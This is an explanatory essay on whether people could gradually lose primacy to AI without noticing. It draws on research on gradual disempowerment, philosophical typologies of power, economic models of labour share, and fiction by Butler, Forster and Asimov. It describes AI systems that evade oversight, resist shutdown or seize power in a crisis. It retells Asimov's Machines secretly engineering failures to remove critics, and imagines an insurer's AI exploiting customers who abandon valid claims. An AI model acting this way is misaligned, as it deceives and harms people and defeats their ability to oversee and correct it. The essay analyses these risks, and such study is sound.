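# Gradual loss of human primacy under dominant AI: could people become subordinate without noticing?

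## What would it mean for people to lose primacy and still be here?

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. People may still live well. For example, a country might have full shops, plenty of good television, and regular elections with respectable turnout. AI systems would draft the bills that elected members pass, decide which firms get credit and where new power stations go, and write most of the songs, films and news. A minister who disliked the budget could complain about it, but nobody left in the ministry could draw up another, and voters would probably punish her for trying, since AI-written budgets had worked well for years.

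People in that country have lost human primacy, the present condition in which human decisions have the largest influence on where civilisation goes. They may also be subordinate, meaning that they live under arrangements that others direct and that they cannot effectively contest or change. Being treated well would not make them any less subordinate.

Primacy requires only that human decisions outweigh any others, so people can have it without controlling civilisation. Nobody steers civilisation today, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument that humanity never had control and so has none to lose. Markets and wars have outcomes that nobody intended, but they still result from human choices. People also hold primacy collectively. Millions of voters, strikers and litigants together have a good deal of say over the tax code, even though a single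 voter has almost none.

### Neither extinction nor a coup

Most of the public alarm about AI in 2026 was about human extinction rather than a gradual loss of primacy. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that began when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. The usual extinction scenario involves a rogue system. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown to become such a system. In the country above, ministries and banks gave AI systems work because the systems did it well, so the systems need not hide anything or resist anyone.

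In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental progress in AI poses a substantial risk even if AI systems never coordinate to gain power. Their reason is that institutions have looked after people largely because they needed them. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), treats such gradual scenarios as a separate class and describes their political end point as a state that AI governs effectively and in which citizens no longer have a working way to take part.

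The two kinds of story can end the same way. One of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, in an essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), expects that humanity could be completely disempowered and die out, either quickly through a rogue AI or slowly. On that view, the comfortable country is a stage on the way to something worse. Even so, losing influence and dying out need separate arguments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the state of humanity along three dimensions: biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and meaningful influence over its direction. A large, healthy population could permanently lose its influence, while a catastrophe that killed enormous numbers might leave the survivors able to rebuild. Showing that AI could take over the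 running of an economy therefore does not establish anything about extinction.

### Three ways to lose power

"Disempowerment" covers several conditions. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales separates three of them, and the discussion below relies on his distinctions. He starts from two senses of "power". Power *over* someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not. Power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things.

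**Domination** is illegitimate power over someone. Bales takes an example of legitimate power from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and the coach acts for their good, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate. One factor he mentions is whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests. Suppose an AI system runs a country's payments and can freeze anyone's account, and no court can overrule it. On the republican view of freedom associated with Philip Pettit, the system dominates the account holders even if it never freezes an account, because its unchecked ability to do so is enough.

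**Incapacitation** is the loss of the power to build a flourishing life, one with food, shelter, friends and something meaningful to do. It can happen without anyone giving an order. Bales imagines AI systems with unbounded goals acquiring nearly every resource and leaving people without what they need. He adds that many systems that each take only a little could together have the same effect, as a swarm of locusts strips a field.

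**Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales sets a high bar for this, because he says humanity has influence if any process in which humans play a central role still shapes those decisions. He counts the whims of a single dictator as such a process, so humanity would remain enfranchised if a tycoon ruled the world through obedient AI, even if nobody else had any say.

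People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, because power *over* others is different from power *to* do things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But someone can become able to do more without making anyone else able to do less. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while other people become healthier. So AI systems could become enormously capable, and come to run almost everything, without taking away anyone's means of living well.

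Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth and a flourishing society on it, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. They might leave the Earth alone because they have some minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy, or because humanity has weapons powerful enough to deter an attack. People would then have what they need for a good life, but no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy.

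In a footnote he adds a more familiar version, a mixed society of humans and AI in which AI exerts most of the control. The country described at the start is roughly like this. A retired nurse there has her pension, garden, choir and grandchildren, and she votes. She has everything she needs for a good life, but neither she nor the prime minister has any real effect on what the country will be like in fifty years.

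Some people would refuse to call the nurse disempowered, and Bales does not think they are simply misusing the word. He thinks the choice of word depends partly on whether the arrangement is undesirable, which he leaves open. He allows that, once the arrangement existed, it might be fair if the AI systems had moral status and outnumbered humans. But he says it would not follow that people deciding beforehand whether to create such systems should welcome the result.

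His paper is about AI systems that actively seize power. He sets aside the case where AI spreads into so many settings that people can no longer understand the world well enough to shape it. His three categories still apply to that case, since they describe what people end up lacking and not how they came to lack it. His assumption that AI systems have no concern for human flourishing fits less well, because in the comfortable country they may serve people faithfully. That makes incapacitation less likely. It also makes domination harder to judge, because the AI systems resemble the coach, though only as long as people can still refuse them as the team can refuse the coach.

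### Richer, with a smaller share

According to Chin and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues expect economic disempowerment in varying degrees, both relative and absolute. People are relatively disempowered when their share of influence shrinks while their living standards hold or improve, and absolutely disempowered when they lose the ability to secure even their basic needs.

A shrinking share of control can feel like good news. Suppose people direct all of an economy of size 100. A generation later, the economy has grown to 4,000, and people direct 200 of it while AI systems direct the rest. Household surveys would show a boom because people now command twice as much as their parents did, but their share of the total has fallen from 100% to 5%.

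People could hardly fail to notice absolute disempowerment, since hungry people know that they are hungry, though they may be wrong about the cause. The claim that people could become subordinate without noticing is therefore about relative disempowerment. Relative disempowerment can still harm people. A group that directs 5% of spending can be outbid for land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented.

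### What it takes to notice

"Noticing" is a loose word for at least four different achievements:

1. seeing that something is changing;
2. recognising the change as a loss of influence;
3. judging it to be bad;
4. being able to do something about it.

A loss goes unnoticed only when people fail to *see* the change or fail to *recognise* it as a loss. In the imagined parliament, one member may not see the change because it took twenty years and nobody published figures on who drafts the bills. Her colleague may see it but not recognise it as a loss, because he thinks of the drafting system as better office software that has freed him to spend more time with constituents.

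A member might instead know exactly what has happened and approve. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He writes that humans are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and that AI could be much better on every count if it is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people it serves want or would endorse. He thinks it might be a grave mistake not to hand over control. Davidson is aware of the handover but disagrees with its critics about its value, so more evidence that it is under way would not settle the argument.

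However, Bales points out that one way to exercise power is to shape what other people believe and want. If AI systems had formed the approving member's preferences, her approval would count for less, even though she could describe the handover accurately. Bales does not class this as disenfranchisement but says it raises similar issues. Approval can therefore be a considered disagreement about values or a product of the change the person approves of, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

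People could also recognise their loss of primacy but be unable to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and their reasons are mostly about coordination. Companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence policy and public opinion, which brings them more money. Decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people lose their positions to others who don't. People in this situation could understand all of it and hate it, but better information would not give them the power to change it. The influence on public opinion, however, could also keep people from recognising the loss.

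In any large society, someone will notice a loss of human primacy and publicly object to it. The claim that the loss could go unnoticed is therefore interesting only if "unnoticed" means that too few people see and recognise the change for it to become a public question.

### Delegation that people can take back

People often hand over decisions to surgeons, pilots and central banks without being considered subordinate to them. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that someone who delegates may keep the right to decide, the option of a replacement, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Meaningful influence requires a practical ability to set the important aims, challenge decisions and change the terms, but people need not supervise every action or understand every component. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people lose both that influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

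They use two quantities to keep these matters apart. The first, *H*(*t*), is how much effective influence people have at time *t*, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The second is a probability:

*Q* = P(not *E* | *F*)

Here *F* is a process driven by AI, such as the steady transfer of decisions to automated systems, and *E* is the permanent loss of meaningful influence. *Q* is thus the chance that people will keep or regain their influence, given that the process is under way. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so they are aids to thinking and can't be measured directly.

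*H* and *Q* can change independently. By analogy, a patient under anaesthetic has an *H* of about zero for three hours but an excellent *Q*. A parliament whose members overrule the drafting system every week has a high *H*, but its *Q* begins to fall if they close the only school that trains people to write a budget. An observer who checked only how much say people have today would miss that decline.

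A right to take a decision back also means little without the ability to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone, and the minister at the start, who can by law reject the budget, may be an example. Whether she is subordinate depends on whether the country could then produce a workable alternative within a few months, using people or a rival system under human direction. If it could, it has only delegated the job. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they build formal criteria on that definition. They similarly argue that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A ministry that no longer writes the budget, for example, may still decide what the budget is for.

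Failing to notice the loss also matters more if it can't be reversed. People who can still take the decisions back can correct the mistake when they find out, but if they can't, they will find out too late to do anything about it.

### How far AI has come

The scenario supposes that AI surpasses people in most domains, and at the end of 2026 it surpasses them in some. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Drawing on that update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgement lags behind. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered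 none of them useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg and OpenAI.

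Allocating capital and drafting laws take a great deal of judgement, so the AI systems in the opening picture would have to be better than this to deserve people's trust. But people may trust them before they deserve it. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity can lose varying degrees of control through AI far below superintelligence. A ministry that wants to save money can hand over its drafting well before AI drafts laws better than its staff do.

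## Where does the idea of an unnoticed handover come from?

The idea of a comfortable handover to machines is much older than AI. In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter to the editor titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist, had signed it "Cellarius". He proposed that machines evolve, with usefulness to people playing the role that natural selection plays for animals and plants. In his account, people keep improving machines because they benefit from it, and more people spend their lives tending them every day, without anyone ever deciding to give up power. Butler wrote that man will eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably be better off than in his present "wild state".

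Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, much as people need sheep. He also saw that this reason would disappear once machines could reproduce by themselves, and people have an interest in helping them gain that ability.

Butler's letter is partly a joke, with a passage on the courtship of steam engines, and it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler added that anyone who replies that this is impossible has admitted that people are already enslaved and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". That conclusion is too quick, because people can depend on something that doesn't direct them, as a city depends on its sewers. Butler had shown that people might come to depend on machines, which is only part of being subordinate to them.

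The English novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined life in such a world in *The Machine Stops*. His people sit alone in identical underground rooms, where they press buttons to get food, music and beds, and to see their friends' faces. They came to live this way because they wanted comfort and because their work became specialised. Each person learned more about his own duties on the Machine and less about his neighbour's, until nobody understood the whole Machine. A Central Committee announces the big changes but does not really cause them.

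Forster's characters do notice faults. Gasping sighs creep into the music and the bath water begins to stink. When a lecturer called Vashti complains, she asks whether others have complained too, and the committee in charge of repairs refuses to tell her. So she can't find out that other people have the same problem, and after a while she hears the sighs as part of the tune. People get really angry only when the beds stop arriving, and then they suspect that someone is "trying to make himself king", though no one is. Vashti's son Kuno understands that people built the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so. His mother thinks he is mad, and the authorities have already refused to let him have children.

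### A machine that keeps working

Forster's Machine eventually breaks down, and the survivors learn how helpless they are just before they die. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), has no such breakdown. In 2052, four calculating Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the world economy. As robots, they must obey Asimov's First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. War and famine are over, and people follow the Machines' instructions voluntarily because that works best.

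Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico runs two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain falls short. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries that the Machines are failing. When he asks one to explain its steel error, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He can't have the Machines checked, because engineers used one artificial brain to calculate the design of the next, ten times over, and no human can follow the result.

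Byerley visits the officials who run the regions. Ching, in the East, cheerfully admits that his job is a sinecure and that the Machine does all the work. Byerley points out that waste there has grown nearly a hundredfold, from about 0.001% of turnover to almost 0.1%. Ching says this is because industry has become bigger and more complicated. Szegeczowska, who runs Europe, is glad of the rest. She compares her region to a people who lived quietly under Rome for four hundred years: "It was a sort of death, but it was restful". Mackenzie, in the North, says that the Machine is only a tool and that capable people are still in demand. All three know about the troubles, and each has a sensible reason not to worry.

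Byerley suspects sabotage. Several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a club of powerful men who hate being "the Machine's office-boy", and he plans to outlaw it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that he has things backwards. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A manager who ignores his instructions gives the Machine data about how he disobeys. It can skew the next instruction so that his disobedience produces the result it wanted, which means that disobedience cannot explain the errors.
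2. The Machines work for everyone, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity. Economic disruption is the greatest harm, and destroying the Machines would cause the most disruption. They must therefore protect themselves.
3. They do this by arranging small failures that cost their opponents their positions. They are as gentle as they can be. One plant owner loses his business and becomes an engineer at a competitor's plant, with less pay and responsibility.
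4. They keep quiet about it because people would be unhappy and humiliated to learn who was steering, and that would be harm too.

In Forster's story, habit and specialisation keep people from understanding their situation. In Asimov's, the Machines deliberately keep people ignorant out of kindness. They are perfectly obedient, but their duty to prevent harm is so broad that it leads them to conceal their own power.

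Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its future. Calvin answers that it "never had any, really," because people were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces they didn't understand. When Byerley exclaims, "How horrible!", Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" and says that all conflicts can now be avoided.

It is hard to call either Calvin or Byerley simply wrong. Calvin passes over the important fact that the Machines adjust to defeat opposition, which the weather never did when people built sea walls. She herself predicts that they will frustrate Byerley at every turn if he moves against the Society. But Byerley can't point to much suffering, since the known victims are a few managers with worse jobs. If he is right to be horrified, the reason must be something other than people's welfare. Calvin helps his case when she speculates that the Machines might lead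 humanity into a farming society or a caste system without telling anyone, if that turned out to be best.

Calvin admits that her theory is a guess, and Byerley has no way of testing it. The canal would be late whether the Machines were making mistakes or quietly removing their critics. Calvin also believes that Byerley was a robot himself, though she asks, "What difference would it make?" He had his body atomised when he died so that nobody could ever prove it.

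### Too slow to object

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about real automation, but at first he mostly feared the people who might use it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he discusses a proposal by a Dominican friar named Dubarle for a governing machine that would gather data on production and public opinion and work out the state's best move. Wiener thought such a machine would be far too crude to take control of humanity, but he feared that some group would use it to control everyone else. He advised readers not to take Butler too seriously, though he expected modern people to accept machine-made decisions without asking much about the principles behind them.

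By 1960 Wiener took Butler more seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he complained that the public dismissed Butler's prediction because people assumed a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. Draughts programs were already a counterexample, since they could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

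Wiener thought people might fail to object to what a machine does because, although they can always criticise it in principle, they may not understand what it did until long after it has finished. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but he can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his body. A society could likewise keep the off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener also thought that complete obedience and complete intelligence are incompatible, and suggested that a clever Greek slave must often have directed the actions of a duller Roman master.

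In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener added that failsafe devices protect only against dangers that people have already recognised, and that remote dangers to the whole human race "do not bear a label on their face". This point applies to a gradual loss of influence better than his point about speed does. Most of his examples are sudden, such as a machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war, whereas a handover that takes forty years leaves plenty of time to understand it if someone is looking.

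### Drifting into dependence

The most quoted description of a slow handover comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people during a 17-year bombing campaign against modern technology. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, where Kaczynski's name appears only on the next page. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) reprinted the passage and called Kaczynski criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

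Kaczynski thinks people will lose power to machines without choosing to hand it over and without the machines seizing it. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Meanwhile, society will grow more complex, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then, he writes, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". People need not be deceived at any stage, since they can see each step and agree to it as an improvement on the last.

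Kaczynski also considers a case where a small elite keeps control of the machines. A kindly elite might look after everyone else, give them wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who was dissatisfied until they no longer were. People might be happy, but they would have "the status of domestic animals", roughly as Butler had predicted. Kaczynski thinks this would be a disaster, though Butler, at least on the surface, had thought it an improvement.

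Joy showed the passage to friends. When he told the computer designer Danny Hillis about his worries, especially about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis meant this as reassurance, but it also describes what people who worry about an unnoticed handover fear.

### Whimpers and measurements

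Philosophers then began to count slow losses among the great disasters. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) deals with events that would destroy humanity or permanently cripple its potential, and it includes a category of "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation survives but gradually loses the things people value. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) he described how that could happen. If minds can be copied and edited, those that give up play, leisure and perhaps even consciousness may outcompete those that keep them. No individual can stop the process by refusing, since others will take its place. Bostrom argued that preventing this might require a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. Asimov's Machines, working together, look a lot like a singleton, so creating one to prevent this loss of control could lead to another kind.

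Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), sorted permanent dystopias by who wants them. In some, competition traps everyone in a world nobody wants. In others, a small group imposes its wishes. In a "desired dystopia", most people want the world they have, perhaps because they share a moral blind spot. One of his examples is a humanity that deliberately replaces itself with machines, not realising that they can't feel. People in a desired dystopia approve of their world, so they wouldn't vote to change it. But their world is a dystopia only by an outsider's standard of value.

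In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the argument to machine learning, a technology already in use that is very good at pursuing goals people can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. In his scenario, as AI grows more powerful, measurable goals increasingly drive society and people become less able to correct its course. The figures look good throughout. People do get richer for a while, and well-informed people sincerely disagree about whether things are going well. Christiano thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong. He also described a second, more violent failure, in which AI systems that seek influence take over during a crisis.

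Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) is about many AI systems interacting, with none in charge. In one of his stories, firms automate their management because those with slower human managers lose business. The automated firms trade more and more with each other, and people struggle to tell whether this activity benefits them. By the time they are sure it doesn't, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them, and the firms go on to use up resources that people need to live. Closing down one company would not help, because another would do the same work.

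The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes with "accumulative" ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes her scenario as a slow convergence of smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights. She compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. Her scenario ends in collapse, so it is further from comfortable subordination than Asimov's or Ord's. The paper objects that she, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that worsens the harms but leaves out feedback that would slow them. It also calls it implausible that a society would fail to reflect on such large changes in its condition. This is a fair complaint, and the novelists handled resistance better. Kuno and the Society for Humanity both resist, and Forster and Asimov explain why they fail.

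Much of what Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 was therefore familiar. Kaczynski had already described a handover that nobody plotted, and Critch had already identified competition as the driving force. Kulveit and colleagues added the argument from need, which applies Butler's point about machines and their human keepers to whole economies and states. On this account, the economy and the state can drift away from what people want even if no AI system schemes or pursues a badly chosen target, and each does exactly what its owner asked. Nor does anyone have to make a serious mistake, since a ministry that automates its drafting and a bank that automates its lending may each be making the right decision, considered separately.

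## How could people lose influence when each step benefits them?

Kulveit and colleagues explain in six claims how a series of sensible decisions can leave the public with less influence:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them silently, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
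3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, the state and culture shape one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If they all drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even the ability to keep themselves alive.

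Most of the argument rests on what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, the influence people have without trying to use it. For example, a government keeps its hospitals open partly because voters would punish it for closing them, which is explicit alignment. But even a government that never held elections would want hospitals, because sick people can't work, pay taxes or fight. This second reason applies even if nobody campaigns for hospitals or knows about it. Kulveit and colleagues think people find implicit alignment hard to appreciate because they have never seen a society without it.

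Open influence, such as voting and buying, also depends on the silent kind. A minister respects an election result partly because thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers might refuse to work for a minister who ignored it. A shopper can reward a good bakery only if she has money to spend. So voting and buying could come to matter much less even if a country kept its elections and shops and changed none of its laws.

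Institutions can need people and still treat them horribly. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people's labour and used violence to stop them from withholding it. People therefore gain influence from being useful only if they can refuse to work.

### When firms stop needing workers

An insurer might have 400 claims handlers whose work an AI system could do at a tenth of the cost. If the manager replaces them, her customers will pay less and have their claims paid sooner, and if she doesn't, a rival will undercut her. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm can copy an AI worker almost at once, whereas a person needs years of training. Students who expect the job to disappear will stop training for it, so the firm will also have fewer good people to hire.

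The handlers' wages used to give them some say in what the economy produced, because shops and builders competed for that money. If the insurer's savings go to AI companies that spend them on chips and power stations, the economy will produce more of those and less of what the handlers wanted.

The insurer also loses the people who might have objected to its decisions. It may already profit from refusing valid claims, since some customers give up. A human handler might feel bad about this and approve the claim anyway, or tell a newspaper. An AI system that the firm had trained to cut costs could instead work out which customers give up most easily, which would make the firm better at profiting from refusals.

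People could lose some of their influence while they still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well than the work of people without AI. At the insurer, for example, a person might still sign every letter while the letters grew harsher.

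Most people would probably like the result in the short run. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that almost all goods and services would become much cheaper. People might enjoy their luxury flats for a long time while the machine economy kept growing, and their disempowerment would still be only relative. Duvenaud expects the frightening phase to come later, when something basic such as land or power becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

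### Eighty per cent richer

People could lose most of their share of total income even if their own income rose every year. Suppose that all income goes to people today, and that for the next 20 years output grows by 20% a year while people's income grows by 3%. These growth rates are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Years from now | Output (today = 1) | People's income (today = 1) | People's share of income |
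|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.16 | 47% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.34 | 22% |
| 20 | 38.3 | 1.81 | 4.7% |

After *t* years, people's share is (1.03/1.20)^*t*, which halves about every four and a half years. Their incomes grow 3% every year, a rate most governments would welcome, and after two decades they are 80% richer. But by the fifth year they have already lost more than half of their share, when they are only 16% richer and the change is only starting to look dramatic.

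People can still buy plenty of films and phones, because automated firms can make more of them, but nobody can make much more land. If the price of land rises in line with output, it will cost about 38 times as much, and people's whole income will buy less than a twentieth of the land it buys today. Relative disempowerment could become absolute in this way, starting with the poorest, even though measured incomes never fell.

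The example assumes that the rest of the income goes to automated businesses, which spend it on their own growth. That is a big assumption, because businesses have human owners, who may want dividends.

### What happens to wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives a falling share of income for workers from a formal model. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. He assumes that each kind of work takes a finite amount of computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He doesn't assume that firms will automate everything, since compute is scarce at any given moment and some jobs may not be worth automating.

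The model divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless its price explodes. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, growing food, advancing science, making decisions and policing. Supplementary work is pleasant or useful, but growth can continue without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and judicial work as examples, and admits that academic economics may be one too.

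He proves that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it, and that some supplementary work may stay entirely human. If his examples are right, most of the jobs that only people do will carry little power, though judges would be an important exception. If a society automates its decisions and policing but leaves hotels and live music to people, they will still have a lot of work but will have given away most of their control.

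When all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the total supply of compute, *H* is the compute needed to do everything human workers can do, and *A* is the output per unit of compute. The output of workers and machines adds up to *A* × (*Q* + *H*). Workers earn *A* × *H*, so their share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*).

Suppose that all human skill is worth 100 units of compute. Workers earn half of all income when the economy has 100 units of machine compute, and 1% when it has 9,900. Their wages are the same in both cases, because neither *A* nor *H* has changed. This limit also applies to people who do supplementary work, since firms would automate their jobs if their wages rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace them.

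Restrepo puts a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations per second and all of today's computers combined at 10^21, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. But he cites an estimate that compute could reach 10^54 in the long run, which would make *H* negligible.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income tends towards zero, yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they would work outside it only if they earned at least as much. Individual workers can still lose badly. If compute is the scarce factor, firms automate step by step and total wages rise smoothly. If clever algorithms are the scarce factor, wages can drop suddenly when a new one arrives. The smooth path fits an unnoticed loss much better, because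 workers would probably notice a sudden pay cut.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less sure that workers will gain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers start from partial automation, so the comparison doesn't show that they would be better off. Scarce materials such as rare earths might also hold back growth. Restrepo accepts that his zone would have to compete for scarce resources, but replies that people own those resources too. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the shareholders of AI firms could gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive what their work is worth. Finally, they object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for decades in tasks that machines could already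 do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Restrepo's model tracks labour's share, which is different from humanity's share because the owners of the compute could all be human. If his assumptions hold, workers lose their ability to halt the economy by refusing to work. He writes, "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse." After AGI, it would hardly matter. A general strike would then be little more than a large demonstration, and workers would have lost their silent influence even if everyone's pay had gone up.

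### When governments stop needing citizens

Governments have their own reasons to replace people with AI. A tax office that uses AI may catch more fraud, and an army that uses it may react faster than the enemy. But human officials and soldiers can refuse orders, as when a clerk deliberately loses a file or a platoon declines to fire on a crowd. A government that no longer employs them doesn't have to worry about such refusals, and if it also gets its revenue from taxing AI companies, it has little reason to worry about ordinary taxpayers either.

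At first, people might get quick permits, safe streets and generous benefits from a state that their votes barely affect. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely increasingly on AI advisers, and thinks this will make voters feel better represented, at least in the short run. He also expects every party to promise to protect jobs, and every government to break that promise because keeping it would mean falling behind. Voters could then replace one government after another without changing the policy.

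In the absolute version, the state withdraws its protection. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and could protest all day, Duvenaud thinks governments would stop tolerating the civil disobedience they tolerate now. Governments would also lose a reason to let people move freely, since nobody would have to get to work. Wiblin saw a tension, because people with so much time to make trouble sound powerful. Duvenaud agreed and said governments would crack down for that reason.

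Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, one that gets its income from oil or another resource and so needs little from its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is the more interesting case because most of its citizens live fairly comfortably but can't vote out their king, which is close to what relative disempowerment would look like.

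### Taxes, oil and soldiers

The best tax experiment on whether governments listen to people because they need them took place in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government randomly chose some of 356 neighbourhoods and sent tax collectors door to door in them. Most residents had never paid a formal tax. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared these neighbourhoods with those the collectors had not visited. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid property tax from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made residents about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%, even though taking part cost them about a day's household income.

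Most comments at the meetings were demands for better services or more say in politics in exchange for paying tax. One resident complained about erosion that the government had ignored and asked, "so why should we pay?" People who had registered but not paid were especially likely to take part, which suggests they were bargaining.

This is good evidence that people demand more from a government that tries to tax them, but it doesn't show that the government then gave them more. It also doesn't show that people in an old democracy would demand less if the state stopped taxing their wages, since they might keep making demands out of habit.

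Oil states provide evidence about governments that don't need to ask their citizens for revenue. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the existing studies and found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic. The difference is more than trivial but varies a lot between regions and institutions. Other political scientists doubt that there is any worldwide effect and attribute the pattern to the history of the Middle East and North Africa. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

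*The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall, 2017) uses a statistical method to fill gaps in the data and finds a negative link between oil and democracy that appears only after many governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and could take the profits themselves. If the same is true of AI, profits that stay with private companies would free those companies from depending on the public before they freed any government.

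The evidence about soldiers is weaker. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) theorise that conscripts fight hard only if they have something to gain, so a ruling elite that needs a mass army promises to share its wealth or power. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link between conscription and the vote worldwide since the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime, and it had no connection with other kinds of democratisation.

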